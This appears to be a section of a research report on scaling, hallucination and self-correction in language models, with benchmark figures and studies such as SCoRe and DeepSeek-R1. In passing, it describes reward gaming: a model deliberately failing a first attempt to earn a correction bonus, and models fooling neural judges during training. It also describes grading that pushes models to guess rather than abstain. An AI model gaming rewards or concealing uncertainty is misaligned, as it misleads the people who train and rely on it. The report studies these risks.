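Size can help even with a task that a small model can already do. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger network may contain several circuits for the same calculation, so that their errors partly cancel out. If this were the only benefit of size, running a smaller model many times and taking the most common answer might work as well. They tested this with Gemma3 12B, generating enough answers per turn to match the number of tokens that written reasoning uses. Voting helped only slightly, and the model still did worse than a larger one that answered once. This result covers one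 model on one task, but it suggests that size gives more than a set of independent attempts would.

### Why accuracy falls during a run

The models became less accurate from turn to turn. One possible cause is the growing length of the *context*, the text in front of the model. Another is self-conditioning, the effect of the model's own earlier errors. Rewriting the record of earlier turns separates the two effects. If every earlier answer in the record is correct and the model still does worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, the length must be the cause. Any further drop when the record contains wrong answers must come from the errors, because the length is the same.

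Both the length of the record and the errors in it hurt performance, but size only helped with length. Given a correct record, larger models did better at turn 100, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. But even these three got worse as the share of errors in the record rose.

This is a problem for pure scaling, because self-conditioning may come from an ability that improves with scale. Pretraining trains a model to infer what kind of text it has been given and continue it, which is how GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. A list of wrong totals is also a set of examples, so the most likely continuation is another wrong total.

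The models that avoided the effect by reasoning first were Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, which may weaken its tendency to continue the preceding text, whatever it contains. The record also left out the models' earlier reasoning, so they may have treated each turn as a new problem.

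Changing the prompt helped less. Ordinary models asked to reason step by step still became less accurate as errors accumulated in the record. Instructions to check the previous total before adding to it helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself. Deleting older turns did help, but a running sum needs only the latest total, while an agent overhauling the hotel's booking system needs to remember its earlier changes.

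Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks, which other researchers had annotated. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA, 33 per cent on WebShop and 48 per cent on ALFWorld. These figures are rough because people can often disagree about whether a step in such a task was correct.

### Adding up the whole list at once

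In another version of the task, the model gets all the words together and has to give the final total. Each model was measured by the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without written reasoning, no model tested got past six words, not even Kimi K2 with its trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add up four. DeepSeek-R1, a version of V3 trained to reason, managed over 100.

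In 2025, GPT-5 had by far the best result, at 2,176 steps. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors came at a constant rate, GPT-5 would have made one uncorrected mistake about every 9,750 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet one about every 1,900. Newer models have replaced all four, so these numbers are most useful for comparing kinds of model. They aren't comparable with Qwen3-32B's 15 turns, because that test used a 50 per cent threshold and gave out the words one at a time.

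A network could in theory add up a long list in a single pass, because the additions can be done in parallel. So a developer might one day train a model to do well on this version without any reasoning. To guard against that, the researchers also had models multiply chains of two-by-two matrices, which computer scientists generally think can't be done in parallel in the same way. The pattern was much the same, and without reasoning the models couldn't multiply even two matrices.

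Size alone lengthens the task a model can execute, in line with the first of the five claims, but from a very low starting point. Reinforcement learning and inference compute raised the length from under four steps to over 100 on a network of the same size. But adding numbers is an easy test. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, which also involve choosing among many possible actions.

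### Facts that a larger model still can't know

The dictionary in that experiment held every fact the model needed. In ordinary use, a model relies on facts it learned in training, and some errors would remain however large the network became. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower limit on how often a pretrained model *hallucinates*, or makes up plausible falsehoods, about certain kinds of facts.

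The proof starts from a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she saw only once. The chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is then about 20 per cent. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays in a training text appear exactly once, about a fifth of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new.

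A model is *calibrated*, as the term is used here, if the claims it produces with a given probability make up about that share of real text. About a fifth of the birthdays a calibrated model states will be for people missing from its training data, because the same is true of real text. The training data doesn't show which date is right for these people, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong, so about a fifth of the birthdays the model states will be false.

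Most of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions should make hallucination less likely. They assume that the world doesn't change, every statement in the training text is true, each document contains at most one such fact, and nobody gives the model a misleading prompt. They also assume that the facts are arbitrary, so nothing else in the text implies them, that false candidates greatly outnumber true ones, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. They would expect more hallucination in practice, where training text contains errors and prompts can be unfamiliar.

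The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound. More training text would help if it repeated the facts that had appeared only once, but it also adds new facts. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of their bound becomes vacuous when the training text is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements. A further assumption about the probabilities removes that dependence on size.

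The bound doesn't cover everything that people call hallucination. A well-known book is mentioned many times, and arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn, so there's no statistical reason for a model to invent the book's title or get arithmetic wrong. A model may still make both errors, but a better model could in principle avoid them.

### Does "I don't know" escape the bound?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and are allowed to abstain. Their main idea is that producing true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can be turned into a judge of statements by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. Suppose we test this judge on a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones. Then

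error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E the number of possible false ones, and δ a measure of how badly calibrated the model is. If the judge can do no better than a coin toss on some kind of fact, and false statements vastly outnumber valid ones, then a calibrated model will be wrong about nearly everything it says of that kind.

For arbitrary facts, they derive a more specific bound, which holds with at least 99 per cent probability:

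error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that contain the only answer to some question, and E is the number of wrong answers each question has, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples and s at 20 per cent, the model's error rate must be at least 18 per cent minus δ.

The strength of the bound therefore depends on δ, which pretraining pushes towards zero. Suppose a model gives too little probability overall to the statements it rates as likely. Raising all of those probabilities by the same factor would lower the loss, and training tends to make such easy improvements. So when a model is very good at minimizing the pretraining loss, δ is small and the bound is nearly as strong as it can be.

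A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that looks up answers in a database and abstains when it finds nothing. These models don't contradict the theorem, because they abstain far more often than the people who wrote the training text, which makes δ large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models that have had no further training.

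More pretraining won't make a model abstain more often than its training text does, and people rarely write that they don't know an obscure fact, such as a stranger's birthday. The habit of abstaining has to come from later training or from the harness. This counts against the claim that larger pretraining is enough by itself, at least for work that depends on obscure facts, but it doesn't affect the other four claims.

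### Why later training may reward guessing

Models still hallucinate after further training, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so a model scores best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software.

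One proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If t is 0.9, each mistake loses nine points, and a model that is 10 per cent sure of its answer loses eight points on average by guessing. Guessing raises its expected score only when it is more than 90 per cent sure.

This argument about incentives doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from the grading. Some errors that look like guesses have other causes. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and got it right. V3 was poorly suited to the task, mainly because it reads text in chunks instead of letters, and changing the scoring would not have helped it count.

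Many of the facts the hotel's agent needs appear in no training text, such as whether this hotel counts the day of departure as a night. If the answer is in the code, the agent can look it up. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, because one can check its answer against the document. If the answer isn't written down anywhere, the agent should ask someone, but tests that reward guessing give it no reason to.

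### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Experiments can vary a model's size and hold most other things fixed. Companies that sell models change many things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of their progress is due to scale.

The closest thing to a public test of larger pretraining is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, estimates how benchmark scores rise with compute, using Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models. These range from 1 to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months. GPT-4.5 scored on or above that trend.

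GPT-4.5 was still a disappointment, even though pretraining had improved it about as much as the trend predicted. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* quotes Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Anthropic had achieved this by means other than larger-scale pretraining.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and was better at many useful tasks, including coding. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier version of GPT had used more than the last. Until 2024, most language models had used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in later training. Then developers learned to train models to reason, and Epoch estimates that this let them get the same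 performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch's illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could now spend $20 million on pretraining and still $2 million on later training.

OpenAI may still have needed the extra compute. Epoch thinks that giving a model of GPT-4.5's size the same later training would have taken more time and experiments than OpenAI could manage with competitors so close. The estimate also covers only the final training run, while OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

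### Scaling up reinforcement learning

The first gains from teaching models to reason don't count as scaling in any sense, because the method was new, but the later ones may. OpenAI reported that o3, its second major reasoning model, used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, the first. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guesses that this explains most of the improvement, since the underlying pretrained models were probably not very different. If so, it supports the second claim, that larger training of every kind is enough. But this is one comparison between two products, with an outsider's guess about the cause, and is far weaker evidence than there is for the scaling law in pretraining.

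Reinforcement learning also used little compute at first, but that couldn't last. When it takes 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, tripling it adds about 2 per cent to the total. Once it takes as much as pretraining, tripling it doubles the total. Epoch AI cites one estimate that this compute grows tenfold every four months, a rate that would take it from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to an equal amount in eight months. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that such growth couldn't continue for much more than a year, after which developers would have to increase their total training compute again.

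### What the Epoch Capabilities Index shows

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, which allows comparison between models from different years. Epoch's tables give GPT-4 (March 2023) a score of about 126 and GPT-5 (August 2025) about 150. Epoch estimates that most of the leading models over roughly the same period used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Under the Chinchilla formula, tripling the compute barely changes the loss. Most of the gain therefore probably came from better methods, better data, and more computation at the time of use.

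The index has kept rising. OpenAI's first small reasoning model, o1-mini, scored 137 in September 2024, and Epoch AI calculates that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's page on the model. By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #195*.

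Models that don't reason before answering improved by only 6 points a year, but those 6 points can't simply be credited to pretraining and the other 8 to reasoning. Developers have put their best efforts into reasoning models, so the 6 points measure progress in a neglected line of products. Reasoning models also benefit from improvements to the pretrained models they start from.

### Pretraining speeds up again

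In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for the *log-perplexity* (the loss defined earlier) of the company's models after pretraining alone. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for the newest models. If the logarithm is natural, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the true next token a probability of 37 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means 47 per cent. These losses aren't comparable with Chinchilla's, because OpenAI measures them on its own computer code.

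In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi reads the accompanying graph as showing little improvement in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. That fits the evidence from the ECI. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. The loss fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards.

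Pachocki thinks loss matters more than anything else. In his view, pretraining creates a model's abilities, and prompts and reinforcement learning mostly bring them out. He reports that when OpenAI moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began to produce groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics. Zvi accepts this account but doubts it shows that the lower loss was the cause, because so much else was improving at the same time. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He also lists weaknesses of loss as a measure, including that reasoning before answering adds a great deal of ability without changing the loss.

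There are also doubts about the graph. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi relays a concern that the figures may not account for this. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, which Zvi thinks is possible but unlikely. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Kalai and Vempala's theorem supports this objection, since even an excellent predictor of text will make up birthdays.

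If the steep fall is real, it revives the case for pretraining, but not necessarily for scaling alone. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to help from AI systems. Because research changes the method, this explanation doesn't separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods.

### Compute, data or method?

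People outside the AI companies can separate the effects of better text and better training recipes only in small experiments. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, took a typical public recipe for building a model and a typical public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

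The two gains overlap, since making both changes together was equivalent to only about 15 times the compute, or 1.57 times per year. An earlier estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues was 3 times per year, or about 730 times over the same six years, but their uncertainty range ran from 1.5 to 64 times per year, which includes both figures.

On the definition used here, using more text counts as scaling, but choosing better text is a change of method. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the largest of these small models would have been trained on about 6 billion tokens, and the 2019 collection already held 9 billion. So the gain must have come mainly from the quality of the text, which people improved by filtering, for example by training a second model to pick out useful pages.

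Applying these results to the largest models is risky, because Chinchilla took nearly 60,000 times as much compute, by the usual way of counting, as the largest run in the experiment. The researchers suspect that filtering matters less for big networks because they have room to absorb mediocre text. They also think the main value of better recipes was to make large training runs possible, because older designs became unstable or ran out of memory as they grew. An experiment on small models can't detect that benefit.

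Credit for progress is generally hard to divide between design and compute. If a new design allows a developer to use ten times more compute, the gain belongs to both, and any percentage split is arbitrary. New ideas also depend on compute. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* calculates that a model as good as GPT-3 had come to need 170 times less compute than the original, but cautions that this doesn't measure what ideas achieved by themselves, because researchers need compute to find and test them. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, and less for final training runs or serving customers.

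Historical data can't settle how much scale delivers by itself, because scale and efficiency have grown together. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* plots 231 language models that become both larger and better over the years, but it's unclear how much of the improvement came from each. The supply of compute is still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

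There seem to be no public estimates of the training compute used for GPT-6 Astra or the other closed models of 2026. Outsiders therefore can't compare the rise in the ECI with the compute used, or check Epoch's 2025 prediction that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. The companies have better evidence but share little of it. METR examined how fast AI research was speeding up at Anthropic in October 2026, and saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the following year. According to Globaia, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

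## Can a model be trained to catch its own mistakes?

A larger model makes fewer mistakes, but in the horizon formula, repairing a mistake has the same effect as not making it. The easiest way to repair mistakes would be to ask the model to check its own work.

In 2023 several groups reported that models could correct their own mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiments in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had a model answer a question, told it to review its answer and describe any problems, and then had it answer again with the review in its prompt. The questions were school arithmetic word problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

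| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, word problems | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, word problems | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2, word problems | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Reviewing made every score worse. The researchers tried other wordings of the request on two models. Some lowered the scores less, but none raised a score above that of the first answer.

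The earlier successes had other explanations. Two of the studies used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent on the common-sense questions, but a model that learns its choice was wrong can rule it out and guess again. A third study left useful instructions out of the first prompt and put them in the request for a review. When Huang's team moved those instructions to the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and reviewing lowered the score to 75.1.

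These models are old, and the result no longer describes the best ones, because developers now train models to re-check their work as they reason. It's still a good guide to what goes wrong when a model is only prompted, rather than trained, to do this.

### Noticing an error and repairing it

To correct itself, a model must notice a mistake and then fix it. Huang and colleagues attributed failures of self-correction to models not noticing their mistakes. GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to about three-quarters of the word problems, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse.

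How good does the noticing have to be? Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that a review fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. A review changes the accuracy by

(1 − a)f − ab

so it helps only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a). For GPT-4 on the word problems, a is 0.955 and the ratio has to exceed 21. That is, GPT-4 would have to be over 21 times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to break a given right one. The requirement gets stricter as models improve, since a model that is nearly always right has little to fix and a lot to break.

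False alarms matter on long tasks too. The earlier formula for the horizon holds only if checking never breaks a correct step. If checking breaks a share b of the correct steps, the error rate per step becomes e(1 − r) + (1 − e)b. In the earlier example, a 1 per cent error rate and a check that repairs 90 per cent of errors gave a 50 per cent horizon of 693 steps. If the check also breaks one correct step in a thousand, the horizon falls to 348 steps. If it breaks one in a hundred, the horizon falls to 63 steps, which is shorter than the 69 steps of an agent that never checks.

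### Why copying corrections isn't enough

The obvious remedy is to show the model many examples of good corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, before proposing a better method. They started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy on the MATH set of competition problems fell from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent when it was prompted to review its answers.

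Researchers first collected cases in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and trained it to imitate them. Reviewing then lowered accuracy by 14.2 points, compared with 11.2 before the training. The training data had no examples of leaving a right answer alone. When the researchers added some, reviewing raised accuracy by 0.4 points. Training on wrong answers paired with right answers to the same problem produced a gain of 1.8 points. When pairs of right answers were added to that mixture, the model's reviews neither corrected wrong answers nor spoiled right ones.

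Kumar's team found two reasons for this. One is that the training examples contain mistakes the model made before training. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of those old mistakes but worse at correcting the ones it was now making. The program that learns to steer from someone else's driving has the same problem, and the remedy is similar. The model has to practise correcting the mistakes it makes as it trains.

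The other reason is *behaviour collapse*. A model can score well on the training problems by learning to fix its first attempt, or by learning to get the first attempt right and then repeating it. Training tends to produce the second behaviour, so the model doesn't learn to correct itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning collapsed in the same way, even though it has the model practise on its own mistakes. Both attempts got better, but the improvement from the first to the second didn't grow.

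Their method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), makes the second solution less attractive. In the first stage, the model earns a reward only for its second attempt, and a penalty keeps its first attempts close to what the original model would have written. This leaves plenty of ordinary mistakes to practise on. In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward, r₁ and r₂, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second attempt also earns a bonus of

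α(r₂ − r₁)

where α is a constant, ideally greater than 1. Turning a wrong answer into a right one earns α extra, spoiling a right answer costs α, and leaving the result as it was earns nothing extra.

If α is 2, two right attempts earn 2 points in total, while a wrong attempt followed by a right one earns 3. A model could therefore earn more by deliberately getting its first attempt wrong. That doesn't seem to have happened on the mathematics problems, where first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6 to 60.0 per cent. Training on single attempts raised it slightly more, to 61.8 per cent.

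| Test | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before SCoRe | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Mathematics, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Programming, before SCoRe | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Programming, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

On mathematics, reviewing its answers lowered the model's score by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points after. Nearly all of that change came from spoiling fewer right answers, and only about one point came from fixing more wrong ones. On the programming test, where the team used an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, most of the improvement came from better repairs. So the same training can improve a model's ability to keep right answers or to fix wrong ones, depending on which it lacks.

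SCoRe was a modest success. Leaving out the first stage or the bonus roughly halved the gain on mathematics. The model needed an answer key or a set of tests only during training. Somebody still had to tell it when to review, and Kumar and colleagues trained it for only one round of correction.

### How DeepSeek-R1 came to re-check its work

A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek got a model to re-check its work without rewarding correction. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, of which R1-Zero is the more informative here. DeepSeek made it by training a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with reinforcement learning alone.

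R1-Zero had to write out its reasoning and then an answer. It earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the proper places. A program compared mathematical answers with a key and ran code against tests. DeepSeek didn't use a second neural network to judge the reasoning, because models in training tend to find ways to fool such a judge.

For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. Each attempt with reward r then received a score of

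A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation)

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the 16 attempts. Suppose that four attempts are right and all 16 have the proper format. The right ones score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely, and those in attempts with negative scores less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, there is nothing to learn from that question.

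The model isn't directly rewarded for checking its work. But if it makes a mistake halfway through an attempt, it may still reach the right answer by going back and finding the mistake, and it usually won't if it carries on. Re-checking will therefore appear more often in the rewarded attempts, and training will make it more common. The run had 10,400 rounds of 32 questions, with about 16 graded attempts per question, or about 5.3 million in total.

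During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its reasoning grew steadily longer. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. In an example DeepSeek gives from about then, the model is solving an equation with nested square roots when it breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts going through the steps again.

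This training didn't collapse as ordinary reinforcement learning did in the SCoRe experiments, probably because R1-Zero had no separate first attempt to get right. It could make a mistake in the middle of its reasoning without penalty if it fixed the mistake before giving an answer, and it had tens of thousands of tokens in which to do so.

### Did training create the skill or bring it out?

DeepSeek presented the re-checking as emerging during reinforcement learning, but other researchers soon found signs of it before that stage. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports finding words such as "Aha" and "wait" in DeepSeek-V3-Base's answers to 500 mathematics problems, before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero re-checked more often, but this didn't necessarily go with higher accuracy. That comparison is hard to interpret, since a model may re-check most on the problems it finds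 hardest. In a smaller replication, *Logic-RL* (2025), words such as "check" and "verify" gradually became more common, with no sudden moment of insight.

The ability to catch mistakes seems to start in pretraining. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested models at various points in pretraining by giving them reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by "Wait,". The models could sometimes recognise the error and recover. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters also reflected on its own work, but far less often than a version of the same model further trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

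In 2023, Patel's Skeptic raised the wider question of whether reinforcement learning ever adds abilities. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) lists work on both sides. Several groups have found that this kind of training narrows a model towards things it could already do, and one matched the results by sampling more cleverly from the pretrained model. Others report that very long training extends the set of problems a model can solve, or that self-checking emerges during the training of models with a trillion parameters. Most of the evidence suggests that a weak form of re-checking comes from pretraining and that reinforcement learning makes it routine. An employer would care more about whether re-checking is routine, because a model that can catch its mistakes but seldom tries to will miss most of them.

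### Missing an error because it is one's own

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, devised a way to tell whether a model can't correct an error or merely doesn't. He planted the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the wrong answer, for instance that one plus one is three. In the other, the wrong answer appears at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. He measured the *blind spot* as

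1 − (share recovered from its own errors) / (share recovered from the user's errors)

so that a model which treats both alike scores zero.

On average, 14 openly available models without reasoning training recovered from their own errors only about a third as often as from identical errors by a user, a blind spot of 64.5 per cent. The gap appeared even on sums so simple that no model gets them wrong for lack of knowledge. For example, a model corrects a user who claims that one plus one is three, but stops without correcting the claim when it is in its own reply.

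Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5 per cent of its own errors. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3 per cent, not far short of the 89.4 per cent with reasoning switched on. Models with reasoning training had little or no blind spot even without the added "Wait".

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use after pretraining to teach a model how to answer people. Most are polished replies in which nobody makes a mistake and then corrects it. In the ordinary collections he examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while in one collection written by reasoning models it contained 170. He then trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 5,306 examples from a similar collection, and its blind spot shrank by 76 per cent. Over 98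 per cent of those examples had nothing to do with mathematics, but the model got better at correcting mathematical errors, so it had presumably learned a general habit.

This resembles self-conditioning, which reasoning training also removed. In both cases the model continues its own text as if it were sound.

Not everyone has found such a large gap. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, altered steps in models' reasoning and found that a range of open models, including some with no special training for long reasoning, often corrected them. The two findings are compatible, because a model can correct many of its own errors and still correct fewer than it would if someone else had made them.

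Tsui's headline figure is also a poor guide to ordinary use, as he points out, because he planted the errors. He then tested mistakes that models had made naturally and failed to correct. When he presented the same mistakes as someone else's work, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. They missed the rest whether the mistakes appeared in their own work or someone else's, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to recognise them. If the hotel's agent misunderstands how the hotel counts nights, "Wait" will not correct the misunderstanding.

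The benchmark also can't show whether adding "Wait" spoils right answers, because every answer in it contained an error. In real use most answers are right, so the effect on those answers matters just as much. When Huang's team asked GPT-3.5 to look again at its answers, it spoiled more than it fixed. A harness that inserts "Wait" after every answer could have the same effect.

### Is this scaling or machinery?

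A model that re-checks its work needs no extra software to do so, because the skill is in its parameters. It only has to generate a longer answer. This supports the view that enough training of every kind, with enough inference compute, will deal with many errors without an elaborate harness.

Scaling alone doesn't explain how models learn to catch their own mistakes, though. Pretraining left the skill weak, and some of the usual training afterwards seems to have suppressed it. A different training signal brought it out, and that signal depended on a checker. R1-Zero and SCoRe both used an answer key for mathematics and tests for code. The checker was used before anybody used the model, but the model couldn't have learned the skill without it. This report discusses later how far such checkers can be trusted.

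The main uncertainty is how far self-correction extends beyond tasks with checkable answers. Tsui's small experiment is encouraging because correction learned outside mathematics carried over to mathematics, but both kinds of task had definite right answers. An agent that runs a hotel's booking system for a year has to notice when it should have rebuilt the system instead of patching it, and no one has a definite answer to check that judgment against. A model may learn to output "wait" in such a case without getting better at judging what to do next.

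### Why writing things down lets a model compute more

Re-checking takes extra tokens, which are useful in themselves because they let the model do more steps in sequence. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. It can do many calculations in parallel within a layer, but each layer has to wait for the one before. So in producing one token, the model can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on one another, however wide its layers are.

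Writing down intermediate results removes that limit, because the model can read them back when it produces the next token and start again from the first layer. A model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of working makes 1,000 passes through those layers, each able to build on the last. This may be why models that answered without written reasoning couldn't multiply even two small matrices in experiments by Sinha's team, while reasoning models managed much longer chains.

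Nearly all language models use a kind of network called a transformer. Complexity theorists have shown that, under standard assumptions about how precisely a network represents its numbers, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of parts, each of which can do simple logic or check whether most of its inputs are "yes". If the same transformer writes out long enough reasoning, it can solve problems that probably lie outside TC⁰.

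### Can training absorb any harness?

If a model can learn to re-check its work, perhaps it can learn to do everything a harness does for it. A developer could run the model in a good harness, record what happens, and train the model on the records until the harness is unnecessary. This is called *distillation*. The model inside its harness is the teacher, and the model that learns from the records is the student.

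Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tried this with tiny networks of about 0.68 million parameters. One task was to write strings of correctly nested brackets, and the other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box through a small maze. In one harness, the model proposes a step and a checker estimates the chance V that the model will finish correctly from there. The harness takes the step back with a probability of

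1 − (V after the step) / (V before the step)

or with a small minimum probability if that is larger. If a step cuts the chance of success from 80 to 20 per cent, the harness undoes it three times in four. Another harness used A*, a standard search method, and let the model choose which moves to explore.

Students the same size as their teachers couldn't match them. Students trained from scratch on the records did worse than the original model did without any harness. The original model, when trained further, stayed at about its old level. Neither twenty times as many records nor longer training made much difference.

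Larger students did better. On Sokoban, the biggest ones overtook the teacher that used backtracking. When the teacher used A*, the students' gap to it shrank from 65 percentage points to 13. A simpler harness, which deletes the last four brackets whenever a checker finds a mistake, was easier to learn. Its student came close to the teacher on familiar kinds of bracket string. On unfamiliar ones it got at most 68 per cent right, compared with 87 per cent for the teacher and 65 per cent for the original model, so it had learned very little there. In a separate arithmetic task, a model that had learned to write out nearly all of a 20-step calculation did as well without a harness as with one.

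Some of the gap in the backtracking experiments exists because the teacher could consult the checker at every step and the student could not. But the A* harness had no such checker, only a crude estimate of distance to the goal, and its student also fell short.

### What the proof covers

Gai's team also proved that a certain kind of student cannot reproduce what some harnesses do. An example is the problem of deciding whether one can drive from junction s to junction t on a map with N junctions and one-way streets between them. Suppose the model can only look at the map and report whether a street leads directly from one given junction to another. A harness can solve the problem by using the model to find the junctions directly reachable from s, then those reachable from them, and so on, while keeping a list of where it has been. It needs at most N² questions to the model and a list with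 a few entries per junction.

The student gets the whole map and has to answer by itself. It may write some reasoning first, but the length of that reasoning can grow only logarithmically with the size of the map. Gai and colleagues prove in two steps that no such student with a fixed number of layers can get every map right.

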